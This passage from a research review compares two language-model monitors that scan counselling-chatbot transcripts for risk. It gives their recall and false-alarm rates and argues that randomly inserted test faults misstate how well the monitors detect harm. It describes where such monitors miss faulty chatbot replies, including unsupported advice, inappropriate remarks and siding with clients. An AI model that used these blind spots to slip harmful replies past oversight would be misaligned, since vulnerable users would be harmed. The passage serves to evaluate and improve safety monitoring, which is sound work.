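The other two methods use a language model to read the transcript. *SafetyScan* (Suffoletto and Preiksaitis, 2025) tests its method on 37 conversations between young adults and a chatbot that counsels them about drinking. People had already confirmed that these contained nothing of concern. The researchers copied each conversation and inserted one randomly generated statement into the copy, such as a mention of suicide by the client or an unsupported treatment recommendation by the chatbot. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational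 Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) describes ASTRA, which uses GPT-5 to check a whole conversation for eight kinds of risk. Szoke tested it on 100 conversations that clinicians had invented, about half of them with subtle signs of risk.

| | FAST | SafetyScan | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Trained people | Language model | Language model |
| What gets a verdict | Conversation, and single replies if needed | Transcript | Whole conversation |
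| Faults found | Not measured | 34 of 37 | 68–100%, depending on the kind |
| False alarms | Not measured | None in 37 clean transcripts | At least one in 7 of 100 conversations |

SafetyScan's true recall could be anywhere from 78% to 98%, and its false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%. If 1% of a service's transcripts contained a fault, precision could be as low as 10%. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the journal the researchers submitted it to stopped considering it in December 2025.

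ASTRA looked for four kinds of risk in what the user wrote and four similar ones in what the chatbot wrote. Its recall shows which side is harder:

| | User | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 100% | 74% |
| Harm to others | 94% | 93% |
| Flirting | 100% | 94% |
| Misuse of the tool, or rude and inappropriate remarks | 85% | 68% |

A user's message counts as "self-harm" if it expresses such thoughts, and a chatbot's reply counts if it encourages them or fails to respond properly. ASTRA recognised every user who was thinking of self-harm but missed about 6 of the 23 conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. All three of SafetyScan's misses were also faults of the chatbot: two inappropriate remarks and one unsupported recommendation. Recognising signs of distress may be easier than judging whether a reply was good enough. If so, the good results of monitors that read users' messages,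 such as MindGuard, do not carry over to monitors that read replies.

Errors also add up across ASTRA's eight verdicts. Each verdict was right in at least 91% of the 100 conversations, but 22 conversations had at least one wrong verdict. Szoke warns that the results do not show ASTRA is ready for use in real services.

### Why inserted faults may be easier to find

Suffoletto and Preiksaitis had little choice but to insert faults, because their transcripts appear to come from the trial described in Recovery Research Institute's *Prompting change*, in which reviewers found no unsafe replies. Inserting a fault also lets the tester know exactly where it is and compare the scanner's results with and without it.

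But a randomly generated statement does not fit the conversation around it. Suppose a client and the coaching chatbot are discussing which evenings she drinks, and the chatbot suddenly recommends an unproven supplement. In her next message, she keeps talking about Friday evening as if nothing had happened. A scanner could flag this transcript because one line is out of place, without detecting that the advice is unsound. In a real conversation, she might have asked about supplements first, and the bad recommendation would read like a natural answer. The invented distractors in NVIDIA's test were easier to resist than the human-written ones for much the same reason.

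Inserted statements also tend to be textbook examples, because whoever writes them starts from a category such as "discriminatory language" and writes something that clearly belongs to it. Some faults can't be inserted as a single line. For example, the coach that took its clients' side did so over many replies, and ARC's fault was leaving out steps.

Inserted faults may be harder to detect than real ones in one respect. Real faults often occur in several consecutive replies, as ARC's drift did, and a user may object to them. Either would give a scanner more evidence than one inserted line in a long transcript.

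A tester could measure the effect of the poor fit by inserting harmless sentences that are equally out of place, such as a remark about train timetables. If the scanner flags those too, it is detecting the interruption rather than the harm. A better test would have clinicians rewrite one of the chatbot's own replies so that it contains a fault but still answers the client's last message and leads into the next.
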